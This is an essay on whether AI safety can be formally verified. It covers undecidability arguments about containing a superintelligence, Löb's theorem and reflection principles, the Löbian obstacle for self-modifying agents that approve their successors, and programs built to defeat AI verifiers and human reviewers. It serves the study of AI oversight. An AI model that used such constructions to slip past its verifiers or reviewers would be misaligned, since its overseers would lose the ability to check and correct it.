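The proof shows that no single method can sort all programs into harmful and harmless. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful operation. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a machine limited to such programs could not solve the hardest problems facing society. Computability theory does not prove this claim about what a useful machine must be like.

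In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary subroutines, because developers could design an AI that does not. It grants that complex programs may still have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

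Even a machine that runs arbitrary programs can be proved safe in a given respect. For example, an interpreter whose language has no command for deleting files can still carry out any computation, and a proof that it never deletes a file may be short. Whether the interpreter is safe becomes undecidable only if the programs it runs can reach the harmful operation.

The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the control program to allow every harmless action. A control program that blocked whatever it could not prove harmless would let no harm through, but it would also block some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that at best a small error rate will remain, but all of those errors could be harmless actions that the program blocks.

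Gumbau Mezquita makes a broader case in a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. For a system that does not change, the argument combines the theorems of Rice and Gödel with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast for all systems. The claim about speed rests partly on the unproved assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, which Panigrahy and Sharan's time bound does not need.

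Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given requirement. They argue that developers can instead build systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to object that a check of one finite system does not extend to every finite configuration, but grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any fixed finite system, though the search may be impossibly long.

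The objection does not refute the proposal, which needs proofs only about the systems that people choose to build. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows some proofs that cover infinitely many finite cases, such as the proof that merge sort sorts lists of every length.

The preprint's main new theorem is about systems that modify themselves, in which a fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether applying the rule once leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The theorem covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it excludes a rule that accepts a change only with a checked proof that the program stays safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this somewhat limits self-improvement.

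The preprint concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when people know the current one is. Its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and the rule turns every program into one that runs forever on every input except 0. The next version is never safe, so "no" is always the right answer. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe. The preprint's thesis that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate therefore does not follow.

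Another theorem in the preprint concerns verifiers that check finitely many of a program's outputs and approve it if all are correct. For any such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs that behave correctly wherever the verifier checks and incorrectly elsewhere. This is a sound criticism of relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many outputs. But a proof, such as the two-case one for `Max`, does not work by inspecting outputs.

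Gumbau Mezquita also argues that handing the task to a supervisor cannot help, because an adequate supervisor of a general AI would have to be a general, self-modifying AI too, and would be just as hard to certify. Proof checkers do not fit this description, because their kernels do not modify themselves and can check proofs about programs far more complex than the kernels are.

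## Why a stronger verifier has the same gap

A verifier can be extended to handle the case it misses. Let A be an accurate verifier and G<sub>A</sub> its Gödel program, in the version that reads traces. A new verifier, A′, first compares the program it receives with the text of G<sub>A</sub>. If they match, A′ answers "well-behaved". Otherwise it runs A and returns A's answer. Since A is accurate, G<sub>A</sub> is well-behaved, so A′ is accurate too. Anyone who trusts A therefore has equally good reason to trust A′.

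### The repaired verifier's own Gödel program

A′ is also a program, so it has its own Gödel program, G<sub>A′</sub>, which checks traces of A′ instead of traces of A. Suppose someone gives G<sub>A′</sub> the program G<sub>A</sub> and the short trace in which A′ approves it. The trace is valid, so G<sub>A′</sub> runs G<sub>A</sub> on the same pair. G<sub>A</sub> finds that the trace is not a trace of A, because A never approves G<sub>A</sub>, and returns 0. G<sub>A′</sub> then returns "Not 0" and finishes.

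But A′ cannot approve G<sub>A′</sub>, because its approval would again let the program call itself forever. G<sub>A′</sub> is still well-behaved, and people who trust A′ can prove this with the same four cases as before. Adding another special case gives A″, which has its own Gödel program. Panigrahy and Sharan consider training a new system to solve the old program and conclude that this "only pushes the problem one step further".

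Some shortcuts look as if they would end the regress:

- **Add all the special cases at once.** A verifier could approve the Gödel programs of A, A′, A″ and every later verifier in the sequence. It would still be a single program, with a Gödel program that is not on its list.
- **Approve its own Gödel program.** A verifier can contain its own text, so it can recognise its own Gödel program and approve it. That approval is false, for the reason given above, so the verifier is no longer accurate.
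- **Approve the Gödel program of any verifier.** This goes wrong when the other verifier is inaccurate, like the one that approves everything.

Special cases are also a clumsy repair. If someone renames a variable in G<sub>A</sub>, the text no longer matches the special case, so A′ passes the program to A, which cannot approve the renamed copy either. A better repair would give the verifier the general reasoning that people use.

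### Trust as a reflection principle

Suppose a verifier searches for proofs in a formal system, or theory, T. It approves a program exactly when it finds a proof in T that the program finishes on every input. An AI prover paired with a kernel works roughly like this, with the AI guiding the search. One standard choice of T is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the principle of induction and basic rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

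Every approval by this verifier comes with a proof in T, so its Gödel program, G, can take a program and a proof as input instead of a program and a trace.

To trust this verifier is to assume that, for every program P, if T proves that P finishes on every input, then P does. An assumption of this kind is a reflection principle for T. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, define two forms:

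- **Local reflection** has a separate axiom for each sentence φ: if T proves φ, then φ.
- **Uniform reflection** has an axiom for each formula φ(x) about a number x: for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If we number all programs and let φ(x) mean "program x finishes on every input", the uniform axiom is exactly the assumption that the verifier is accurate. Local reflection gives only a separate axiom for each program. The proof that G is well-behaved needs the uniform axiom because G may receive any program as input.

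Adding the uniform axiom to T gives a stronger theory, T′, in which the four-case proof about G becomes a formal proof. A verifier that uses T′ can approve G and its renamed copies without any special cases. But T cannot prove that axiom if the original verifier is accurate. If it could, T would also prove that G is well-behaved, and the verifier would falsely approve G.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

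Two theorems of logic make this limit precise. Both apply to any theory T that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T), the sentence stating that T has no proof of 0 = 1.

The reflection axioms for T imply that T is consistent. For the sentence 0 = 1, the local reflection axiom is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 and 1 differ, the axiom implies that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T). A consistent T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove all of its own reflection axioms.

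A consistent theory is not enough to make a verifier trustworthy. If we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory is still consistent, because PA does not prove Con(PA) and so cannot refute the new axiom. A program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and stops when it finds one will run forever, but the enlarged theory proves that it finishes. A verifier based on this theory would therefore approve a faulty program.

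Löb's theorem, from 1955, identifies which local reflection axioms T can prove. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that one can regard this as a reformulation of Gödel's second theorem, and the derivation is short:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would follow.
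3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. T can prove this elementary fact, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

T can therefore prove the reflection axiom for φ only when T already proves φ, in which case the axiom adds nothing. For example, T proves directly that `Max` is correct, so the reflection axiom for that statement follows trivially. An accurate verifier's T does not prove that G is well-behaved, so it does not prove the reflection axiom for that statement either.

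The problem remains if we adopt reflection as an axiom. The new axioms cover proofs in T, but not the additional proofs that the enlarged theory T′ allows. A logician can use self-reference to write a theory whose axioms state that all its own theorems are true, including those that depend on these axioms. Such a theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a verifier that used it could approve any program.

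### Extending a theory again and again

Each extension is sound if the one before it was, so we can keep extending the system. Turing investigated how far this leads in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). His stated purpose was to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. In one of his main constructions, each step adds axioms of the form "if the current system proves F, then F".

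Let T<sub>0</sub> be PA, and let each later theory add reflection for the one before it. Combining T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on gives a single theory, T<sub>ω</sub>. Here ω is the first infinite ordinal, and ordinals are numbers that continue the count beyond the whole numbers. A program can still list the axioms of T<sub>ω</sub>, so T<sub>ω</sub> does not prove its own reflection principle. Adding that principle gives T<sub>ω+1</sub>.

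Turing was most interested in statements of the form "for each number x there is a number y such that a certain calculation gives 0". "P finishes on every input" has this form, because it means that for each input there is a number of steps after which P has stopped. Turing's question was therefore close to asking whether repeated extension could eventually verify every program that finishes on every input.

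Turing proved that if a program never halts, some version of T<sub>ω+1</sub> proves that it never halts. He expected the result to hold for his larger class of more complex statements too, but could not prove it.

Solomon Feferman later showed that it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short argument, which starts from a local reflection axiom, "if T<sub>n</sub> proves φ, then φ". There are two cases:

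- **T<sub>n</sub> proves φ.** Then φ was already available at stage n, and the axiom adds nothing.
- **T<sub>n</sub> does not prove φ.** Then a program that searches for such a proof never halts, and the axiom follows from that fact.

The same reasoning applies at the infinite stages. However many times one adds local reflection, the resulting theory never goes beyond PA plus every true statement of the form "this program never halts." Even that is not enough to prove, for every well-behaved program, that it finishes on every input.

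Repeated uniform reflection, by contrast, reaches every true statement of arithmetic, including every true statement that a program finishes on every input. Feferman proved this in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962). His proof needed ordinals up to ω<sup>ω<sup>ω+1</sup></sup>. Pakhomov and colleagues allow any well-ordering that a program can compute and find much lower, exact bounds. For statements that a program finishes on every input, ω + 1 steps are always enough, and ω steps are sometimes too few.

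### Why the right extensions are hard to find

Feferman's theorem does not contradict Gödel's result that no single theory with listable axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. For each true statement, some sequence of extensions proves it, but different statements may need different sequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory*, the combination of all these sequences is no longer a formal theory.

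The sequences differ because a reflection principle depends on how one describes a theory's axioms. A program has to list the axioms, and two programs can produce the same list even when PA cannot prove that they do.

A simplified version of Turing's trick shows how much one can hide in the description. Let P be a program that in fact never halts. A second program lists the axioms of PA and, after each one, runs P for one more step. If P ever halts, the second program adds 0 = 1 to the list. Since P never halts, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA.

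We now add the axiom that the listed theory is consistent. If P halted, the list would contain 0 = 1 and the theory would be inconsistent, so the new axiom implies that P never halts. PA can carry out this reasoning, so a single extension is enough to prove this. But we need to know that P never halts in order to know that the added axiom is the harmless statement that PA is consistent.

Turing's construction fixes the description of the first theory, so the trick cannot be used before stage ω, where one chooses a program to combine infinitely many theories. The extensions before that stage contribute nothing to the proof. Turing recognised the problem and wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved. If the theorem was true, one could derive it this way, but only by accepting an assumption that already contained it.

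Feferman's proof is far more intricate but has the same weakness. According to the encyclopedia's account of recursive progressions, recognising a suitable sequence is at least as hard as recognising the truth it proves. There are even endless paths of extensions that each yield every truth of arithmetic. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, and that Feferman emphasised how little his result therefore adds to what anyone can know.

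A wrong choice can be worse than no extension, because the resulting theory may be inconsistent if the program meant to describe an ordinal does not describe one. In the example above, if P did halt, the listed theory would prove everything. A verifier that extended itself along unchecked paths could therefore lose its accuracy while appearing to grow stronger.

One precaution is to accept an extension only after proving, in a theory one already accepts, that the steps leading to it are legitimate. The logician Georg Kreisel proposed this approach, called autonomous progressions, in 1960. Autonomous progressions avoid hidden assumptions, but each of the two he singled out goes only up to a fixed ordinal. A computer could also carry out the whole process, since every step depends on a proof. The process as a whole is then one more verifier, with its own Gödel program.

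Turing answered by dividing mathematical reasoning into ingenuity and intuition. Ingenuity is the ability to find useful arrangements of steps, and a long enough search can replace it. Intuition is the ability to make judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning, and Turing relied on it to recognise that a description of an ordinal is genuine.

Stronger theories are still useful because each sound extension proves more programs correct. The number of extensions needed does reflect how strong a theory is when logicians use natural descriptions of the ordinals, without hidden assumptions.

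### Proving a proof checker correct

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison, then at Intel, used a stronger theory to verify a weaker one. HOL Light is a theorem prover whose kernel has about 400 lines of OCaml. Harrison wanted to show both that the prover's logic, HOL, was sound and that the kernel's code followed it.

He carried out the proofs in HOL Light itself. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent, Harrison changed the assumptions in two ways and proved two results:

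- HOL with an extra axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that a weaker logic, HOL without its axiom of infinity, is consistent.

Both proofs build a model, a collection of sets in which every statement of the logic has a meaning. HOL sorts its objects into types, starting with a type of truth values and a type of "individuals", and forms function types from existing types. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals.

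Without that axiom, a model needs only one individual. There are two truth values, and there are only finitely many functions between any two finite sets, so every type in this model is finite. The model therefore fits inside one infinite set, and full HOL can prove that such a set exists.

The axiom of infinity requires an infinite set of individuals, such as the whole numbers. HOL then has a type for all sets of whole numbers, another for all sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I asserts that such a set exists, one that is larger than the set of whole numbers and larger than the collection of all subsets of any smaller set. Harrison points out that ordinary set theory proves such a set exists, so the axiom is not an unusual assumption.

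Harrison then proved that applying any rule of inference to statements that are true in the model gives another statement that is true in the model. At least one statement is false in the model, so the rules cannot prove it, which means the logic is consistent.

The proof also covers a detailed model of the kernel's code, including how it renames variables. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved this step. For example, a function may take a truth value called x, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also called x but has an unspecified type. If a user then sets that type to "truth value", a program that doesn't first rename one of the variables will confuse them, and the function will return its own argument. Harrison proved that the kernel's renaming method is correct.

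The model left out the kernel's rules for defining new constants and types. It also treated OCaml functions as mathematical functions, which hides some features of the language. Harrison knew of one real gap of this kind. OCaml programs could alter text strings after creating them, which weakened the protection around the kernel's data. Ten years later, *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) added the rules for definitions and showed that an implementation of the kernel in another language, CakeML, follows the logic.

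A bug in HOL Light might have allowed a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but a different internal design. Rechecking the proofs there protects against programming errors, but not against a flaw common to both logics.

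Someone who doubts that HOL is consistent gains nothing from the result that uses axiom I. If HOL were inconsistent, HOL with an extra axiom would be inconsistent too and would prove anything, including that HOL is consistent. The result helps someone who accepts both logics but worries about mistakes in the rules or the code. The result for HOL without the axiom of infinity needs no new assumption. It serves much the same purpose, because a variable-renaming bug would normally produce a contradiction with or without that axiom.

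### Trusting a successor

An AI system that builds its own replacement faces the same limit. The LessWrong term *tiling agents* refers to agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose a system acts only if it finds a proof in a formal theory T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand over to a successor that uses the same rule and theory. The system cannot predict every action the successor will take, but it can prove that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe. To approve the handover, it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" for every possible action. That step is a reflection principle for T, and by Löb's theorem T proves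 it only for actions that T already proves safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

A system with a stronger theory can approve a successor with a weaker one. If T<sub>1</sub> includes reflection for T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> includes it for T<sub>1</sub>, and so on, a system that uses T<sub>5</sub> can approve one that uses T<sub>4</sub>. After five replacements, the current system uses T<sub>0</sub> and cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory. Each system also reasons from weaker assumptions than its predecessor, which is a poor basis for self-improvement.

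Benja Fallenstein proposed parametric polymorphism as a way around the obstacle. It uses a theory, K, with a symbol κ for a whole number whose value K does not specify. For each formula φ(x), K has the axiom "if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". The system takes an action only if K proves that the action keeps things safe for the next κ steps.

The system can now approve a successor with the same rule and the same theory. If κ is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. Otherwise, suppose the system can prove that its own next step is safe and that the successor will then take over. The successor acts only on a proof in K that the following κ steps will be safe, and the axiom guarantees that κ − 1 of them are. Together with the system's own step, that makes κ safe steps, as the rule requires.

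K avoids the contradiction because it cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would prove its own consistency. Its axioms hold for every value of κ, which can be shown by induction from outside K. When κ = 0, the new axioms require nothing. If all the axioms hold when κ = n, everything K proves is true for that value, so they also hold when κ = n + 1. People who accept this argument can conclude that the system stays safe for any number of steps. K cannot prove this, so the system's own guarantee is weaker than the one its designers can give.

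A more practical option is to keep the checker fixed and check each change separately. This needs no reflection principle, because the system never has to approve a successor's future decisions in advance. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change the rules of the level below. A person or a language model may propose a change, but the change takes effect only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof that it adds new behaviour without altering what existing programs do.

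In one of Amin's examples, the system accepts a rule that lets a number act as multiplication, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because that change can have no valid proof. The conditions for accepting changes can also change, but only through a check at the next level up.

All these checks rely on the same Lean kernel, which is outside the system. If the system could also replace the kernel, it would need a justification for relying on the new one, and the Löbian obstacle would return. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection, including Feferman's work, among the open questions for such systems.

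## Whether a human reviewer closes the logical gap

An organisation can have a human review every program on which its AI verifier abstains. This works for a Gödel program, because anyone who trusts the verifier can prove the program correct. But a second AI could also prove it correct, and a program can be built to defeat the human reviewer too.

### The premise that the reviewer adds

The reviewer's proof consists of an argument that the Gödel program G is well-behaved if the verifier A is accurate, and the premise that A is accurate. The argument is an ordinary proof about a short program, so A can supply it if A can write proofs. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, describes the same division for formal systems. The Gödel sentence of a system F is a formula that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is sound, it can prove "if F is consistent, then its Gödel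 sentence is true", but it cannot prove that F is consistent, so it cannot use this result to prove the Gödel sentence.

The certificate is therefore only as good as the premise the reviewer contributes. Suppose the reviewer is 99% confident that A is accurate. G is well-behaved whenever A is accurate, so the reviewer should be at least 99% confident that G is well-behaved. The figure can be higher because many of A's mistakes would leave G well-behaved. G runs forever only if A approves a program that runs forever when given its own text and the trace of that approval. If the reviewer thinks that even an inaccurate A has a 50% chance of never making this mistake, confidence in G rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5%.

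A reviewer can use the premise more than once. If 100 programs are all correct provided that A is accurate, the reviewer can be at least 99% confident that all 100 are correct. If each certificate instead depended on a separate premise, with independent chances of error, the figure could be as low as 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. But with a shared premise, one mistake about A can invalidate every certificate.

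An accurate verifier makes no errors, so being 99% confident that A is accurate is very different from believing that A is right 99% of the time. If A answers correctly on 100,000 randomly chosen programs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on programs of that kind is below about 3 in 100,000. The tests cannot show that the rate is zero, and they provide little evidence about other kinds of program. A proof about the verifier itself, like Harrison's for HOL Light, is much better evidence, though it also depends on assumptions.

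Trust in A may also be mistaken. Suppose a bug makes A approve a program Q that takes a program and a trace and runs forever whenever the trace has an even number of steps. If A approved Q in a run of 5,000 steps, G never finishes when given Q and the trace of that run. A reviewer who certified G would have approved a faulty program, even though every step of the reasoning was valid. Rereading the proof would not reveal the problem, because the error is in A's answer about Q, a program the proof never mentions.

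### When one run is enough

The simple Gödel program calls A on its own text and loops forever if A approves it. The reviewer does not need to trust A in order to certify this program. If A is deterministic and has a time limit, anyone can run A on the program and see the same answer the program will get when it runs.

| A's answer | What the program does | What the run shows about A |
|---|---|---|
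| "Well-behaved" | Loops forever | A is inaccurate |
| "Not well-behaved" | Returns 0 | A is inaccurate |
| "Don't know" | Returns 0 | A made no error on this program |

Whatever A answers, the observer learns whether the program finishes. An answer of "don't know" proves that it does, even if A is wrong about every other program.

A cannot use this shortcut. If A ran itself on the Gödel program to get its own answer, that run would have to start another, and so on until the time ran out. Nor could A compute that its answer was "don't know" and then output "well-behaved", because its answer would then be "well-behaved" and the program would loop. A separate verifier could run A, get "don't know" and correctly approve A's Gödel program, but it would have a Gödel program of its own.

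The observer must run the same A that the program will call. If A is a language model on a remote server, this means using the same version, settings and random choices. An update between the two runs could change A's answer and therefore what the program does.

One run shows much less about G, the version that reads traces. If A approves G, the observer knows that A is inaccurate. If A answers "don't know", the observer learns only that A made no error this time. G runs any program that A has approved and that takes a program and a trace as input, so whether G finishes on every input depends on A's approvals of other programs.

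More runs would help only a little. The reviewer could run a million approved programs of this kind, each on its own text and the trace of its approval. If they all finished, that would show that G finishes on those million inputs, but A could still be wrong about the next program. If one were still running after a week, the reviewer couldn't tell from that alone whether it was slow or would never stop. To certify G on every input, the reviewer needs a general reason to believe A's approvals.

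### A second AI in the reviewer's place

The proof about G does not require a human. Let B be another AI verifier whose assumptions include A's accuracy. B can go through the same four cases and approve G, even if B is worse than A at everything else. This works because G examines traces of A, not B, so B's approval does not change what G does, while A's approval would.

However, two AIs can't fully vouch for each other. Suppose A and B search for proofs in the formal theories T<sub>A</sub> and T<sub>B</sub>, both of which include Peano arithmetic, and each theory proves that the other is consistent. Then A can make the following argument in T<sub>A</sub>. If T<sub>A</sub> were inconsistent, it would have a proof of 0 = 1, and B could check that proof and prove in T<sub>B</sub> that T<sub>A</sub> is inconsistent. T<sub>B</sub> also proves that T<sub>A</sub> is consistent, so T<sub>B</sub>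 would be inconsistent, which contradicts what T<sub>A</sub> proves about it. T<sub>A</sub> therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Only one of the two AIs can rely on a proof that the other's theory is consistent.

Panigrahy and Sharan consider one verifier at a time, but their simple program is easy to extend to two. If A and B are deterministic and always finish, the following program defeats both:

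```
procedure Both
    if A(Both) == "well-behaved" or B(Both) == "well-behaved" then
        loop forever
    else
        return 0
    end if
end procedure
```

If either verifier approves `Both`, the program loops and the approval is false. Two accurate verifiers therefore withhold approval, so the program returns 0. The answer "not well-behaved" would then also be false, so both verifiers have to abstain. B could approve G by assuming that A is accurate, but to approve `Both` it would also have to assume that it is accurate itself.

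A third party who trusts both verifiers can certify `Both`. If they are 99% confident in each verifier, the chance that at least one is inaccurate is at most 2%, so they can be at least 98% confident in the program. The same construction works for any number of verifiers, but the guaranteed confidence falls as the number grows. For ten verifiers at 99% each, it is 90%.

### A program that reads the reviewer's decision

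A program can treat a human reviewer in the same way if it can read the reviewer's decisions. Suppose a company keeps an approval register. For each program, the reviewer, R, enters "approved" or "rejected" or leaves the entry blank. The register closes at a deadline, and then the programs run.

```
procedure Reviewed
    if the register shows that R approved Reviewed then
        loop forever
    else
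        return 0
    end if
end procedure
```

`Reviewed` loops forever if R approves it and finishes if R rejects it. Either decision is wrong, so an accurate reviewer has to leave the entry blank, and the program then finishes.

R can work all of this out before the deadline, but entering the conclusion in the register would make the conclusion false. A colleague who trusts R can certify the program in a separate record, and so can an AI that assumes R is accurate. In this case the AI can approve a correct program that R has to leave undecided. After the register closes, R can also see the blank entry and correctly say that the program will finish.

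The program uses only what R wrote down, so the construction would work however R thinks, even if human minds could do things that no computer can.

Something similar could happen by accident, as with software that drops its memory checks once a verifier approves it. Suppose a server stops every task after an hour, except for programs that a reviewer has approved as certain to finish. If a program has a bug that would make it run forever, the server stops it after an hour unless the reviewer has approved it, in which case it does run forever.

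### When a team counts as one procedure

The trace-reading program G needs a system whose steps it can check, but it doesn't need access to anyone's decisions. A human and an AI form such a system if written rules determine every decision they make together. For example, the reviewer might be required to run A and, if A abstains, to compare the program with a template for A's Gödel program and approve it if they match. A computer could follow the same rules, so the team is a single verifier with its own Gödel program. If the team is accurate, it cannot approve that program.

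The result also holds if the rules leave some choices to chance, because the theorem covers randomised systems. Adding more reviewers does not change it, as long as rules determine how their opinions combine into a verdict.

Reviewers usually also rely on unwritten judgment. G cannot check a trace of that judgment, so the theorem applies only if some program would make the same decisions. If a computer could simulate the brain, such a program exists, but no one knows how to write it out. It would also have to include everything the reviewer reads and hears while deciding. Chalmers argues similarly that a formal system could learn of its own consistency from an outside source without contradicting Gödel's theorem, because it would be using more than its own resources. Likewise, if a reviewer gets advice from a colleague partway through, a procedure described at the start no longer captures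 how the reviewer decides.

When a reviewer's judgment is unwritten, it is hard to construct a Gödel program for that reviewer, and other people have less to examine when they decide whether to trust the reviewer.

### The claim that minds escape Gödel's limits

The philosopher Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that human reasoning is beyond any program. If that were so, a human reviewer would have an advantage that no second AI could match. Lucas wrote that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but the machine cannot produce it. A person "standing outside the system" can see that the sentence is true, so Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine.

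Building a better machine does not answer this argument, because the new machine has its own Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time, not all of them at once. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough, because anyone who holds that the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and Lucas can then point to a truth that this machine cannot prove. He claimed only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better overall.

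The argument works only if the machine is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. If the machine is a model of the person, the person has to be consistent too. Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but called these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent system would prove any statement. He conceded that a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time, as one did in early set theory. He concluded that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all.

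The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that people may need to assume they are consistent and still be inconsistent. It also recounts the computer scientist Drew McDermott's example of Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map contained an error that nobody exposed until 1890. Even consistency would not be enough for a software reviewer, since a consistent theory can still prove that a faulty program is correct.

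The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a difficulty raised by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a detailed understanding of the system, and if a formal system does describe human reasoning, it may be too complicated for anyone to understand that well. This is less of a problem for an AI verifier, because its developers have its code and can construct its Gödel sentence from that, however large the model is.

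Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and used the same trick on Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he does not, the sentence can be true, and everyone else can say so. `Reviewed` puts R in the same position. Whiteley's sentence shows that people as well as machines can miss truths about themselves, though it does not prove that Lucas is a machine.

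### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the debate with two books. His early argument resembled Lucas's, but *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains another that does not require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is sound. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to critics. In outline, a mathematician considers any formal system F and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose F contains exactly the methods of proof available to me.
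2. I trust those methods, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which adds to F the statement that F contains exactly my methods.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from my own methods and the added statement, and F′ contains both. This is a contradiction, so F does not contain exactly my methods.

Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. He located the problem in the second step, where the mathematician is certain of being sound, and showed that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mathematician is a machine.

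Chalmers's proof uses a sentence S, "I do not believe S." Someone who believed S would notice that they believed it, and their belief that they believe S would contradict S. A person who is certain they are consistent therefore concludes "I do not believe S." But that is S, so they now believe S and are inconsistent. The proof assumes only that the person knows some arithmetic, can draw simple inferences and is aware of doing so. Chalmers concluded that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

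Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician gives verdicts only on statements of the form "this program never halts". He imagined an oracle that affirms such a statement exactly when it is true. The oracle can consistently believe in its own reliability because S does not have that form, so the oracle never has to give a verdict on it.

The restriction helps the oracle because no program can do what the oracle does. If a reasoner is a program, "I never assert S" means that a certain search never halts, so S has the required form and the contradiction arises again. Whether mathematicians can be certain of their own soundness therefore depends on whether they are programs, which is the question the argument was meant to settle.

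Logicians have since tried to state the argument precisely. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, says it requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements containing those same notions, which is also how paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" arise. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that without restrictions on these notions the premises are inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, showed that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. Stern did find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but judged the resulting argument implausible.

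Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the assumptions about proof and truth that defenders of the earlier arguments seem to need. The paper cites results showing that no argument from those assumptions can establish that the mind is not a machine. The assumptions do imply Gödel's more cautious conclusion that either no machine can match the mathematical output of an idealised human mind, or there are mathematical truths that even such a mind cannot prove.

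Gödel believed that no machine matches the idealised human mind, but he did not think he could prove it. If some machine does match it, then that machine's Gödel sentence is a true statement that no reviewer could prove. In the usual construction, this sentence is a claim that a particular program never halts.

### What Panigrahy and Sharan claim instead

Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI. They cite critiques of the older argument, including LaForte, Hayes and Ford's *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism* (1998), and say the core objection is that people cannot be certain of their own soundness either.

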